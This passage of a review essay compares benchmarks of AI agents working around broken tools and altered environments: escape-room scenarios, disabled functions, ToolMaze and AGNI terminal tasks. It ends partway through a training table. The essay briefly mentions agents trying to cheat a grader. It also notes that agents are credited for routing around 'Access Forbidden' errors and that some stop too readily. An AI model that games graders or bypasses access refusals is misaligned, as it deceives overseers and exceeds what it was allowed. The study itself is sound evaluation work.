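Across the eight models, those that find more routes tend to get better marks. The correlation between routes found and each of the three marks is between 0.64 and 0.75. Park and colleagues argue that routes and marks don't rise together, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads on routes and originality while other models lead on elaboration and groundedness. That is true of the leaders, but it's too strong a claim about all eight models. Eight models are too few to conclude much more.

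There are exceptions. Qwen3-30B's failed attempts scored higher for originality than Claude Haiku 4.5's, but Qwen3-30B found 7 routes and Haiku found 25. The judge rated GPT-5.4 mini better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at justifying its actions, but GPT-5.4 mini found 9 routes and Sonnet found 30.

Stronger evidence comes from changing the harness while keeping the model the same. When Park and colleagues ran the four larger models in EscapeAgent, all four found more routes than before, with GPT-5.4 going from 27 to 35. But the average originality of failed attempts fell for all four, and successful escapes took 15 to 19 more steps, an increase of roughly 40 to 70%. EscapeAgent seems to have helped mostly by getting the agents to try more things. An agent that makes many more attempts can still have more original ideas in total, even if its average idea is less original.

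### Two ways of getting stuck

Park and colleagues repeatedly saw two failures in the agents' records, across every model. In the first, which they call mechanism shift failure, one principle stops working and the agent switches to another tool that works by the same principle. In a laundry scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to get past a rusty rear gate. It had already tried a metal pipe, a dolly and a coin, and the prompt ruled out loosening the gate with detergent. It then tried a rolling basket, and later considered smearing the detergent on the pipe. All of these are ways of levering or lubricating the same gate.

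Agents doing different work behave similarly. *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, a 2026 study of machine-learning tasks, found that agents mostly kept refining an unusual approach once they had reached it. They abandoned low-impact approaches (6.5% of cases) even less often than high-impact ones (16.4%).

The second failure is cascade construction failure, in which the agent builds the right tool but applies it to the wrong target. It happens when the tool must be used at an intermediate point rather than on the obstacle itself. In the beehive scenario, for example, the floral lure has to go to the tree. An agent that makes the lure but applies it to the hive has done most of the work and gets nothing for it.

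Park and colleagues give a slightly different example. In a burglary scenario, GPT-5.4 assumed that the number on a reversed sticky note was the code to a fingerprint safe. It typed in one version after another (2518, then 25158108, then 25180000) and never tried the clue on a different object. GPT-5.4 had chosen the wrong target, but it hadn't built anything. Scoring each stage separately would help show where such attempts fail. *Lomekwi* (2026) does this for finding a tool's parts, working out how to build it and using it.

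The two failures also overlap. Claude tried the dolly on the gate, but the dolly was needed for another route, moving one of the laundry machines, which Claude didn't find in any of its four attempts. So it was both stuck on one mechanism and using the right tool on the wrong target. Park and colleagues don't report how often either failure occurred, so we can't tell how many of the missed routes each one explains.

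### ReDNA, step by step

Park and colleagues think both failures have the same cause. An agent normally comes up with ideas with the goal and its past failures in view, and they suspect that it discards unusual ideas before properly considering them. Their harness, ReDNA, is meant to separate coming up with ideas from judging them. They use the beehive to illustrate how it would work.

1. The harness keeps a record of failures for each object. The agent has sprayed the hive with pest liquid, typed in 911, and tried to combine a long stick with a plastic bag. Each of these goes under "beehive", along with the game's response. If the agent repeats an action and gets the same response, the harness raises a count instead of adding a new entry.
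2. The harness counts the serious failures on each object, leaving out clicks, which are mostly for looking. When the count for the hive reaches a threshold (the paper gives no number), a special prompt replaces the usual one for the next step.
3. The model proposes two to four actions based on the hive, the scene, the tools in its bag and the permitted kinds of action. In principle, it does this without the goal or the record of failures. It suggests making smoke with the newspaper and a lighter, and spraying the hive with a water hose.
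4. The goal and the failures come back in, and the model chooses. The earlier failures suggest that disturbing the bees makes them angrier, so it rejects the hose and makes smoke.

The record also helps an agent improve an idea that failed. In another scenario, zombies block the entrance to a laboratory, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to hide its smell with an infected rag. The game responded that the smell was too weak. With ReDNA, Claude concluded that the disguise was a sound idea but needed more coverage. It combined the rag with a lab gown, then added a mask, and got through. This depended on an informative error message, which agents in real systems don't always get.

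### How much ReDNA helps

In the main experiment, the models used greedy decoding, always choosing the most likely next word. Park and colleagues then repeated the experiment three times with the temperature raised to 0.7. The table gives the share of routes found in both versions.

| Model | Plain agent, greedy | EscapeAgent, greedy | ReDNA, greedy | Plain agent, 0.7 | EscapeAgent, 0.7 | ReDNA, 0.7 |
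|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 66.1% | 73.2% | 50.0% | 55.9% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.2% | 62.5% | 67.9% | 47.0% | 61.3% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.3% | 60.7% | 64.3% | 40.5% | 48.2% | 56.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23.2% | 41.1% | 51.8% | 24.4% | 29.8% | 53.0% |

ReDNA comes first in every row of both versions, and it also used fewer steps than EscapeAgent in the greedy runs. Its benefit over the plain agent is probably too large to be due to chance, but the size of that benefit is less certain. With greedy decoding, Claude gained about 20 points from ReDNA and came within seven points of the human average. At a temperature of 0.7, it gained 11 points, and ReDNA's lead over EscapeAgent with Claude was no bigger than the spread between Claude's own runs.

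A simpler method, in which the model silently checks that each action is feasible before taking it, was much less reliable. With this method, Qwen3-235B gained five routes and Claude lost five. An agent that rejects whatever looks implausible will also reject some workarounds, although a difference of five routes in a single run could be partly luck.

Park and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with the record of failures but without the special prompt. The plain agent found 27 routes, the agent with the record found 33, and the full ReDNA found 38. So slightly more than half of the gain came from the record alone. This isn't surprising, because without the record the agent retains only its last ten steps. An agent with a longer memory might gain less from the record.

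### Was the goal really out of sight?

Park and colleagues credit the rest of the gain to proposing ideas without seeing the goal, but the prompt they publish includes the goal. ReDNA only instructs the model to propose first and choose second. It makes a single call to the model, with a prompt that contains the material for proposing, then the goal and the failed attempts, then the instructions for choosing. A language model processes its whole prompt before it writes anything, so it had access to the goal and the failed attempts when it made its proposals.

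That instruction may well help, but other parts of the prompt could also explain the improvement. The prompt forbids clicking and moving, so the agent has to use its tools. It also requires the agent to compare several candidates and to change the mechanism that failed. Running the two phases as separate calls, with the goal left out of the first, would show whether hiding the goal matters.

The team did use separate calls in one experiment, on the Alternative Uses Test, which involves thinking of unusual uses for a common object. GPT-5.4's average originality score rose from 2.91 to 3.77 out of 5 with ReDNA. However, the plain version produced all its answers in one call, while the ReDNA version had a second call to select and elaborate, with a list of earlier uses for reference. The extra call might explain the improvement even if the separation had no effect.

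The judge's marks don't settle the question either. Elaboration marks rose with ReDNA in all four models, and Park and colleagues treat this as the clearest sign that the method deepens reasoning. But the judge gives those marks for explaining mechanisms, and the ReDNA prompt instructs the model to explain what the latest failure implies and why its chosen action supplies what was missing. A model that follows those instructions should get a higher mark whether or not it reasons better.

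Originality scores are harder still to interpret. They fell for Claude and Qwen3-235B with ReDNA, as they had with EscapeAgent. The team attributes the fall with EscapeAgent to wide but shallow search, and the fall with ReDNA to the models directing their many ideas towards the goal. Either reading could be right, but the lower scores alone aren't enough evidence for both. Another reason for caution is that human graders' marks for originality correlated with the judge's at only 0.41, compared with 0.62 for elaboration and 0.64 for groundedness. The route counts don't depend on the judge, so they are the better basis for comparing the methods.

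### Repeating what has just failed

ReDNA's record lists failed actions word for word, which might make them more likely to be repeated. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how likely six small models were to repeat a tool call after the transcript had recorded its failure. In a choice among four calls, the probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards. Most of the effect came from the presence of the call's text in the transcript, and an instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. Replacing the text with a description of what went wrong removed about three quarters of the effect.

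The largest of those models had 1.7 billion parameters, and models like GPT-5.4 may be much better at heeding an error, since ReDNA did improve their results. Still, it would be easy to test a version of the record that describes failures instead of quoting them. The list of forbidden finishing actions, which every agent in MUTATE receives, also quotes what the agent is supposed to avoid.

Greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely word, can also make an agent repeat its failures. A failed attempt adds nothing to the forbidden list, so the next attempt starts from exactly the same text. The agent should then make the same moves and fail again, apart from small irregularities in how providers run their models. Agents can also repeat themselves within an attempt. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) describes a model working on a mechanical lockbox, where a failed move leaves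 everything as it was and the model tends to fall into loops. In MUTATE, greedy decoding seems to have done little harm, since the plain agents did about equally well at a temperature of 0.7.

### Routes that somebody wrote down

The biggest limitation for studying improvisation is that the authors wrote all the routes in advance. The game engine recognises only the actions in the scenario file and answers anything else with a failure message. An agent that tries a fifth way to get rid of the bees will be told that it failed, which is misleading if the method would work in a real garden. The judge may give the attempt a good mark for originality, but it won't count as a route.

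The labels on the routes are also somewhat arbitrary. Working out a door code counts as direct use of a tool's properties in the sinking-ship scenario, while working out a laptop password counts as a creative leap in another scenario. This may be why the routes labelled creative leaps weren't much harder to find. In the detailed results for the four larger models without ReDNA, the agents found about 43% of the direct routes, 48% of the routes that rely on a different principle and 37% of the creative leaps.

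None of the four models, with or without ReDNA, decoded the binary override in the burglary scenario or worked out the laptop password. In a scenario about a van broken down in the desert, the agent can call a recovery service, but no model did so in either phase. Asking someone for help is often the best workaround available to an agent in an office, so it would be useful to know whether the models didn't think of calling or couldn't work out how to call within the game.

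The routes don't appear in the agent's instructions, so they are new in the weakest of the senses set out at the start, but most of them must be in the training data. Beekeepers have calmed bees with smoke for centuries, and a model that burns the newspaper may be recalling this and only working out that a newspaper and a lighter can make smoke. GPT-5.4 missed the smoke in all four of its plain attempts and found it with ReDNA, so an agent can evidently know a trick and still not use it. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since these tests, and those models could score quite differently on MUTATE.

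## Functions that stop working

An agent facing the beehive had to work out for itself what a floral lure could do. Office software is easier in that respect because most functions, the named operations that a program can call, come with a description of what they do and what input they need. If one stops working, the agent may only have to find another in the documentation. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could do this after external errors, such as a service going down, rather than after their own mistakes.

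Wang and colleagues' test has 830 questions about the contents of databases and 4,450 functions for answering them. Both come from Spider, a public collection that pairs English questions with queries in SQL, a common language for databases. They kept only the questions whose query has a smaller query inside it. A program turned each query into three functions. One runs the whole query, one runs the inner part, and one runs the outer part on the inner part's result. Every question therefore has at least two solutions, a single call or a chain of calls, with no function in common.

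The functions have numbers for names, so an agent can't guess what they do or recall them from code it saw in training. It has to find them with a search tool that returns up to nine short descriptions at a time, then write Python code to call the ones it picks. When the researchers switch the failure on, the harness disables whichever of the question's useful functions the agent calls first, so the agent can't avoid the failure through a lucky first choice.

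### One question from error to answer

Wang and colleagues print a complete run in which Qwen2.5-72B is asked for the ID numbers and salaries of the employees who report to Shelley.

1. The agent finds function 987, which takes a manager's first name and returns exactly these details. It calls the function with "Shelley".
2. The harness returns an error: "function_987 is currently unavailable. Please try a different function."
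3. The agent considers function 986, which returns the same details but needs the manager's ID number. It doesn't have Shelley's number.
4. It searches for a way to get the number. The first search only brings up unsuitable functions, along with 987 again. The agent adds "first name" to the search and finds function 985, which turns a first name into an ID number.
5. Function 985 returns 205. The agent passes 205 to function 986, which returns employee 206 with a salary of 8300. That is the correct answer.

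The error message is much more helpful than the one about the read-only folder, because the agent learns from it that the function is unavailable and that it should look for another.

### What the failure cost

A program marked each final answer against the one in the database.

| Model | No failure | First function disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |
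| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |

These are old models, from 2024 and early 2025, so the drops are more interesting than the scores. Every model lost between 19 and 30 percentage points. Wang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen2.5 and two of Llama 3.1. Larger models were generally more accurate, but they still lost accuracy when functions failed and weren't noticeably more resilient.

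Some of that loss would occur even if an agent responded perfectly to the error, because it has to find both solutions, when either would have been enough without the failure. To see how much the searching mattered, the team removed the search tool and listed the functions in the prompt instead. When the list contained only the three functions made for the question, the failure barely affected Qwen2.5. When the team added 81 irrelevant functions, Qwen2.5's accuracy with the failure fell below 40%, close to its score with the search tool. So Qwen2.5 could usually act on the error message if the replacement was easy to find.

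In 53% to 66% of the failed runs, depending on the model, the right function never appeared in the search results. In another 12% to 26%, it appeared but the agent never tried it. Only 7% to 14% failed because the agent found only one of the two functions it needed, or used them in the wrong order.

Joining two functions was not especially hard. Most models did about as well when the remaining solution was a chain as when it was a single call, and Llama 3.1 did much better with chains (40.0% against 14.5%). A likely explanation is that an agent is left with the single call only if it began with part of the chain, and it may have begun there because its search had missed the simpler function.

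Vague questions also caused some errors. When the questions included more detail, Qwen2.5's score after a function failure rose from 35.3% to 47.7%, although Llama 3.3's fell slightly. Both models still lost about a third of their accuracy when the first function failed.

### When no route is left

Wang and colleagues also made some questions impossible to answer, so the right response was to stop. Llama 3.3 stopped fairly often, while Qwen2.5 generally kept going until it ran out of turns.

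The paper describes this condition in two ways. In the introduction, the useful functions are present but disabled, each with a clear error message. In the later account of the experiment, only irrelevant functions are available. The second version is surely harder, because an agent that finds nothing can't easily tell whether the function is missing or its search was poor. The experiment also measures persistence in turns, so a model that gives up easily would score well whether or not it understood that the task was impossible.

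### Newer models and more kinds of failure

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested much newer models on ToolMaze, a benchmark with 270 simulated tools for areas such as travel, shopping and office work, and 400 tasks that each require several tools. Each task runs once without a failure and once with each of four kinds of failure. A failure is either explicit, with an error code, or implicit, with a normal-looking result that contains nonsense such as a negative price. It is also either temporary, in which case trying again works, or permanent.

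The tasks come in four levels of 100 each. At the first level, the failed tool has no alternative, so the agent should stop and report a permanent failure. At the second, the failed step has a direct replacement. At the third, the agent has to replace one sequence of tools with another, and the fourth combines several such choices. As in the earlier test, whichever alternative the agent tries first is the one that fails.

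Each model ran with a standard prompt and with one that warned of failures and suggested how to handle them. The table gives success rates after a permanent, explicit failure, first with the standard prompt and then with the warning. The second column gives the average across all levels when nothing fails.

| Model | No failure | No alternative | One step to replace | Sequence to replace | Several choices |
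|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 6% → 21% | 55% → 70% | 23% → 35% | 24% → 32% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76% | 3% → 16% | 67% → 69% | 28% → 33% | 32% → 30% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 5% → 39% | 68% → 75% | 38% → 41% | 28% → 32% |

These models can replace a single step fairly easily, but not a sequence of steps. Claude completed 79% of the third-level tasks when nothing failed and only 23% after a permanent error. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best overall results in the study, but its average across the levels still fell from 71% to 30%, or to 42.5% with the warning. These results are from June 2026.

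With the standard prompt, none of the nine models stopped correctly in more than 9% of the tasks that had no alternative. This is partly because the prompt requires the agent to complete every part of the task and doesn't mention stopping. The marking is also strict. In one published example, a model is marked as failing because it kept using tools after the error, though a person might reasonably finish the parts they could and report the gap.

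The warning includes permission to stop, and GPT-5.5 may have stopped too readily. It correctly stopped in 86% of the tasks with no alternative. But where it had to replace a sequence of tools, it recovered in only 5% of tasks, down from 11% without the warning. On the most complex tasks it succeeded 8% of the time, against 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A prompt that helps an agent recognise when it has no alternative can apparently also make it stop when it could still complete the task.

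ToolMaze also does not measure whether the agent should work around the obstacle. Its permanent errors include "Access Forbidden", "Account Suspended" and "Unavailable For Legal Reasons". After any of these, switching to another tool that can do the job counts as a recovery. In an office, such errors would often be good reasons to ask someone first.

Models handled temporary errors with an error code best, recovering from 81% of them on average with the warning. Some harnesses handle such errors themselves. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a plug-in for Google's Agent Development Kit retries a failed tool up to three times and gives the model guidance on what to change. When an agent with such a plug-in recovers, the recovery is partly due to the plug-in.

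Implicit failures were much harder because the agent had to notice them first. An agent that accepts a negative price, for example, has no reason to look for a workaround. Even with the warning, recovery rates were 37 percentage points lower for implicit failures than for explicit ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 6% of tasks after a temporary implicit failure, and 28% with the warning, although calling the same tool again would have fixed the problem.

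Among the six models with published weights, Zhu and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in parameters went with a gain of 17.9 points in ordinary success but only 4.9 points in recovery. The exact ratio isn't very meaningful, because the six models come from four developers and differ in much besides size, but the direction agrees with what Wang and colleagues found.

### A substitute made to order

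Models score much higher on a simpler test from the same month. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes 300 cases in which a tool breaks halfway through a task. The model reads the record up to and including the error, then chooses the next action. The test ends there, without checking whether the rest of the task would have worked.

For each broken tool, a language model wrote a substitute that does the same job under a different name. In one case, FetchAirQualityAPI breaks while an agent is planning a romantic dinner, and the substitute is GetAtmosphericPollutionData.

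The last column below comes from a separate set of 100 tasks, which the team made impossible by removing the necessary tools and forbidding the model to complete the tasks without them.

| Model | Switched to the substitute | Used some other tool | Retried the broken tool | Refused the impossible task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.0% | 18.3% | 0.7% | 65% |
| Qwen3VL-235B | 77.7% | 16.7% | 4.3% | 7% |
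| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.7% | 14.7% | 4.3% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 76.3% | 17.3% | 5.7% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.7% | 12.3% | 10.0% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3% | 28.3% | 24.3% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 46.3% | 6.3% | 30% |

GPT-4o is the only model here that Wang and colleagues also tested. The gap between it and the leaders suggests that models have become much better at spotting an obvious replacement. But a model that switches tools well won't necessarily stop when the tools it needs are gone. Qwen3VL-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched about as often as Gemini 3 Pro, yet they rarely refused in that situation.

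Sun and colleagues treat switching to the substitute as the best response. That is sensible for a test of recovery, but it makes the third column hard to interpret, because a model that tries some other tool is counted there whether its idea is hopeless or ingenious. Anyone studying improvisation would want to read those answers.

### Recovery is not invention

In all three tests, someone put the alternative into the agent's library before the task began. An agent that recovers by finding it is using a documented workaround rather than inventing one, like an agent that looks up the read-only folder in a Known Error Database.

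The chain in the Shelley example comes closest to invention. It is a modest form of recombination, because the documentation describes functions 985 and 986 separately and the agent has no instruction to use them together. But the agent's prompt includes a worked example in which the output of one function becomes the input of another, so the agent only has to find the right pair.

That test allows more inventive solutions because the program checks only the final answer. An agent could, for example, fetch a longer list of employees, filter it with its own Python code, and still pass. This is an advantage over MUTATE, which rejects any route its authors didn't write. However, Wang and colleagues don't report how often agents used such workarounds, so a correct answer isn't evidence of invention.

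Failure is more informative. An agent that is told to try a different function and can't find one whose description fits has failed at a task that requires no invention. It probably won't do better when no description fits and it has to see an unstated use for a function. This isn't certain, because searching a library of thousands is a separate skill. Qwen2.5 coped well when given three functions, and an agent like that might improvise with a few familiar tools but fail to find the right one among 4,450.

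## Computer tasks whose environment has been changed

An agent at a command line rarely has to search for its tools, because its model has seen most of the commands for copying files, searching text or starting programs many times in training. A test set for such agents therefore doesn't need the huge library in which so many agents struggled to find what they needed when functions were disabled. It can also leave out error messages that name the fault and suggest trying something else, so that the agent has to work out for itself what has gone wrong.

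Singh and colleagues (September 2026) used an automated pipeline called AGNI to make 345 pairs of original and altered tasks. AGNI takes a task that an agent can already do, changes something about the computer without telling the agent, and keeps the altered task only if it is still possible. The team tested seven models on both versions.

### A new obstacle, the same goal

A task in AGNI has three parts. The instruction *I* is the text the agent reads. The environment *E* is the computer as the agent finds it, including its files, programs, permissions and settings. The grader *G* is a program that inspects the result and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. Each task also comes with a reference solution *S*, a script that passes.

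An environmental novelty is a change from *E* to an environment *E*′ that keeps the goal and the grader but breaks an assumption behind a strategy that used to succeed. The read-only folder is an example, because the reporting script assumed it could write there. Changing the desktop wallpaper does not count, because no successful strategy depended on the old one.

"Novelty" here describes the obstacle. An agent may get past a new obstacle with a trick that system administrators already know, so success on altered tasks doesn't show that the agent invented a new workaround.

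The main measure is the adaptation gap, the difference between pass@1 on the original tasks and pass@1 on the altered ones. Singh and colleagues also ran the altered tasks with a short note in the instruction that described the change. This gives two more figures:

adaptation gap = *P*(original) − *P*(altered)

disclosure gain = *P*(altered, with note) − *P*(altered)

recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap

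On the first of the three task sets, GPT-5.5 passed 97.0% of attempts at the original tasks and 74.5% of attempts at the altered ones, a gap of 22.5 points. The seven models averaged 84.1% and 53.4%, a gap of 30.7 points, and their average recovery fraction was 71.7%. A model with exactly those averages would gain about 22 points from the note (0.717 × 30.7), which would raise its score on the altered tasks to about 75%, about 9 points below its score on the originals.

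### How AGNI breaks a working solution

Tests such as ToolMaze use failures from a fixed list. That works when a task needs particular tools, but an agent can usually do a command-line job in many ways, so a failure from a list might affect something it never uses. AGNI therefore starts from what an agent did. GPT-5.5 performs every role in the process.

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails, since no change could then lower the score.
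2. GPT-5.5 reads the runs and lists what the successful ones took for granted, with evidence for each item. An assumption may concern what the agent will find, which commands it can use, what it is allowed to do, or how programs behave.
3. It proposes changes that would each break one of these assumptions. AGNI discards the implausible proposals, those unlikely to affect the agent's behaviour, and near-duplicates.
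4. It edits the environment and writes an adapted solution *S*′. If that solution fails, it gets one chance to repair its work.
5. AGNI runs both solutions in the new environment. The adapted one has to pass, *G*(*S*′, *E*′) = 1, and the old one has to fail, *G*(*S*, *E*′) = 0. GPT-5.5 then makes eight fresh attempts without seeing the adapted solution, and at least one has to pass.
6. Acting as a judge, GPT-5.5 reads those attempts. AGNI rejects the altered task if any successful attempt shows no response to the change, or if any attempt tried to cheat the grader.

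The tasks came from three collections of command-line tasks: Endless Terminals, OpenThoughts-TBLite and Terminal-Bench 2. The pipeline produced 892 acceptable pairs, and the team sampled 345 that varied in difficulty and realism.

### A launch command that no longer launches

One of the original tasks involves MLflow, a program for tracking machine-learning models. The agent has to start an MLflow server in the background, train a simple model on random data, and register it with the server under the name "gpt-5".

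Successful runs started the server with `nohup`, a standard command that keeps a program running after the terminal closes. The hidden assumption is that `nohup` works. AGNI broke this assumption by adding a script of the same name to a folder that the computer searches first. The script does not launch the server. The real command is still in its usual folder, and the server also starts without `nohup`.

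GPT-5.4-mini responded differently to the same error, "Operation not permitted", in two runs. In the first, the agent read the launch log, identified `nohup` as the obstacle and started the server without it. It checked that the server was responding, then trained and registered a model, and passed all three of the grader's tests. In the second, the agent kept trying launch commands that still included `nohup`. It never got a server running and failed all three tests.

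Dropping `nohup` is a small departure from the procedure, since the agent still starts the same server on the same machine. It is an improvised workaround in the sense used earlier, because the workaround appears in neither the instruction nor the error message. But anyone who has run servers from a terminal knows that `nohup` is optional, so the agent's main achievement was finding out which part of its command had failed.

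### What the changes cost

Each model attempted every task five times, with the same harness and at most 32 turns per attempt. The table covers the first task set, from Endless Terminals. The figures for Mistral-Large-3 are approximate because they are calculated from the other models' scores and the published averages.

| Model | Original | Altered | Gap in points | Share of original score lost |
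|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 23% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 34% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.2 | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 63% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 51% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | about 65% | about 24% | about 41 | about 63% |

A model's score on the original tasks does not reliably predict its score on the altered ones. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks but scored almost 13 points below it on the altered ones. The ranking of GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 also reversed.

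GPT-5.5 is level with Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the altered tasks, but the comparison is hard to interpret because two features of the pipeline affect GPT-5.5 differently from the other models. Every change targets an assumption that GPT-5.5's own runs or the reference solution relied on, which may hurt it more than models that approach the tasks differently. This effect is probably small, since all seven models used the changed component in more than 90% of their attempts. AGNI also kept only changes that GPT-5.5 had overcome at least once, which favours it.

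The averages for all seven models fell on every task set:

| Task set | Pairs | Original | Altered | Gap in points | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 140 | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 | 37% |
| OpenThoughts-TBLite | 118 | 63.6% | 37.6% | 26.0 | 41% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 87 | 56.2% | 39.8% | 16.5 | 29% |

Models lose fewer points when the original tasks are harder, partly because their original scores are lower. As a share of the original score, the loss is largest on the second set.

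None of these figures estimates how much an agent's performance would drop after ordinary changes on a working computer. AGNI uses prompts written to produce changes that will lower the score of a weaker or less careful agent. The final sample deliberately mixes mild changes with severe ones, and the size of the gap depends on that mixture.

### More thinking, and newer models

Several of these models can reason at greater or lesser length before each action. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score on altered tasks from 41.5% to 61.9% and reduced the gap between original and altered tasks from 44.0 to 32.6 points. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 22.2% to 35.3%, but its gap narrowed by only 4 points because its score on the original tasks also rose. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort (74.7%) and slightly worse at high effort (70.8%).

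Reasoning effort doesn't explain all the differences between models. With reasoning switched off, Kimi-2.6 passed 83.0% of the original tasks and 65.5% of the altered ones. GPT-5.4-mini at low effort passed 85.4% of the originals but only 41.5% of the altered tasks. Something other than general competence or the amount of reasoning helped Kimi-2.6 cope with the changes, but nobody has established what it was.

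Newer, stronger models still do much worse when a task changes partway through. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) let an agent begin a programming task, saved its work at some point, and had it continue from there twice, once undisturbed and once with a change to, for example, a colleague's code, a running program or the goal. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the undisturbed continuations and 25% of the changed ones, and all 16 other systems also did worse after a change. When the change affected a tool or session that the agent was already using, no system succeeded in both continuations.

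These drops are not comparable with AGNI's gap. The changed continuations had to pass extra checks, such as whether the agent had preserved a colleague's work, so part of the drop comes from stricter marking. The changes also arrive mid-task, whereas AGNI's are in place from the start.

### What happens when the agent is told

GPT-5.5 wrote the notes in the disclosure experiment, which were two to six sentences long. It was instructed to describe the change exactly and never hint at a fix. The notes helped every model, with recovery fractions ranging from 59.2% to 82.1%.

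So in most cases the models could already do what the altered task required. They failed because they didn't find out what had changed, or found out too late. AGNI is therefore largely a test of diagnosis. That is useful to measure, but it is only part of improvising, since Duncker's participants knew exactly what their problem was and still couldn't see that the box could be used as a shelf.

A description of the change can also reveal more than its author intends. If a note said that a script on this computer intercepts `nohup` and refuses to start servers, most readers would stop using `nohup`. The note also spares the agent a failed first attempt that it might otherwise repeat. The recovery fraction therefore probably overstates how much of the gap comes from diagnosis alone.

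Agents that operate a desktop with mouse and keyboard show a similar difference between what they can do and what they do unprompted. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) steered such agents off course and checked whether they returned to an earlier, undamaged state. Agents left to continue the task rarely did. When agents were explicitly told to restore a particular state, they succeeded more than ten times as often. They also received a picture of that state and some context, so, as with AGNI's notes, the prompt gave them information as well as prompting them to act.

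### From noticing a change to getting round it

To find out where the unsuccessful runs went wrong, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label every step of the runs on the first task set by how far the agent had got in dealing with the change. In one task, for example, the agent has to pack two files into an archive under the names `app.log` and `error.log`, but AGNI has added a setting that puts `raw/` in front of every name.

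- **Observed:** the agent lists the archive and the output shows `raw/app.log`.
- **Recognised:** the agent remarks that this name is wrong.
- **Diagnosed:** it works out that an inherited setting is changing the names.
- **Revised:** it switches the setting off and rebuilds the archive with the right names.
- **Solved:** it extracts the log file and completes the rest of the task.

In one run GPT-5.4-mini completed all five stages. In another it recognised that the names were wrong, reran the same command, saw `raw/` again and stopped.

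The same thing happened to Grok-4.20 on a larger scale. It recognised the change in 80.0% of its runs, nearly as often as GPT-5.5 (80.6%), but it diagnosed the cause in only 55.3% and successfully revised its approach in 47.1%, compared with 78.5% and 77.5% for GPT-5.5. Grok-4.20 repeated a failed approach in 40.7% of its runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. After a repetition, its next step was another repetition 45% of the time. Gumaan found the same pattern in much smaller models.

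Runs were also more likely to pass if the agent had diagnosed the problem before changing its approach. For Grok-4.20, the pass rates were 64% with a diagnosis and 20% without, and for GPT-5.5 they were 96% and 68%. The diagnosis probably does not account for the whole difference, because a change that is easy to explain is likely to be easy to fix as well.

There are two reasons to be cautious about comparing these models. GPT-5.5 was both the judge and one of the models judged, and it relied partly on the reasoning that the agent wrote down. Grok-4.20 ran in a mode without reasoning, while GPT-5.5 ran at high effort, and a model that writes less gives the judge less evidence of a diagnosis, even if it has found the cause. However, Grok-4.20 also passed far fewer of the altered tasks, which a program scored. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without reasoning and adapted well, so the mode can't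 fully explain Grok-4.20's results.

Some changes produce no error. In one task, the agent has to count the lines in log files that contain words such as ERROR. AGNI stored the files in UTF-16, a text encoding that puts an extra zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search finds nothing. In one run, GPT-5.5 treated the zero counts as suspicious and repeated the search, but then reported that the words were absent. In another, the weaker GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding and counted correctly. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) examines another failure, in which agents come across helpful information but don't use it.

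More recent results also suggest that identifying a change matters more than trying many cases. In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), agents made decisions governed by a hidden rule, which they could investigate by trying out cases. Partway through, the rule changed without notice. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest, at 67.3%, followed by GPT-6 Sol at 61.9% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 52.9%. They ranked in the same order at identifying what had changed in the rule. Trying the most cases was not enough to score highest, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash tried 113 on average, against 88 for Gemini, and also rechecked old ones most often. However, only eight models took part, and an agent that understands the rule better will score higher both on its decisions and at identifying the change.

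### Training on altered tasks

Singh and colleagues also tested whether training could narrow the gap. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 8,000 tasks from Endless Terminals, none of which appear in the test. Their main method was GRPO, in which the model attempts each task many times and training reinforces the attempts that did better than the others. They also tried ECHO, which also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print.

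Ordinary training used 8,000 unaltered tasks. Two other versions of the training each used 4,000 unaltered tasks and 4,000 altered ones. In the unpaired version, the altered tasks were made from originals that were not among the 4,000 unaltered tasks. In the paired version, the model practised the same 4,000 tasks with and without a change. All three versions used 8,000 tasks, so any benefit can't come from having more tasks.

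| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original | Altered | Gap in points | Altered score as share of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
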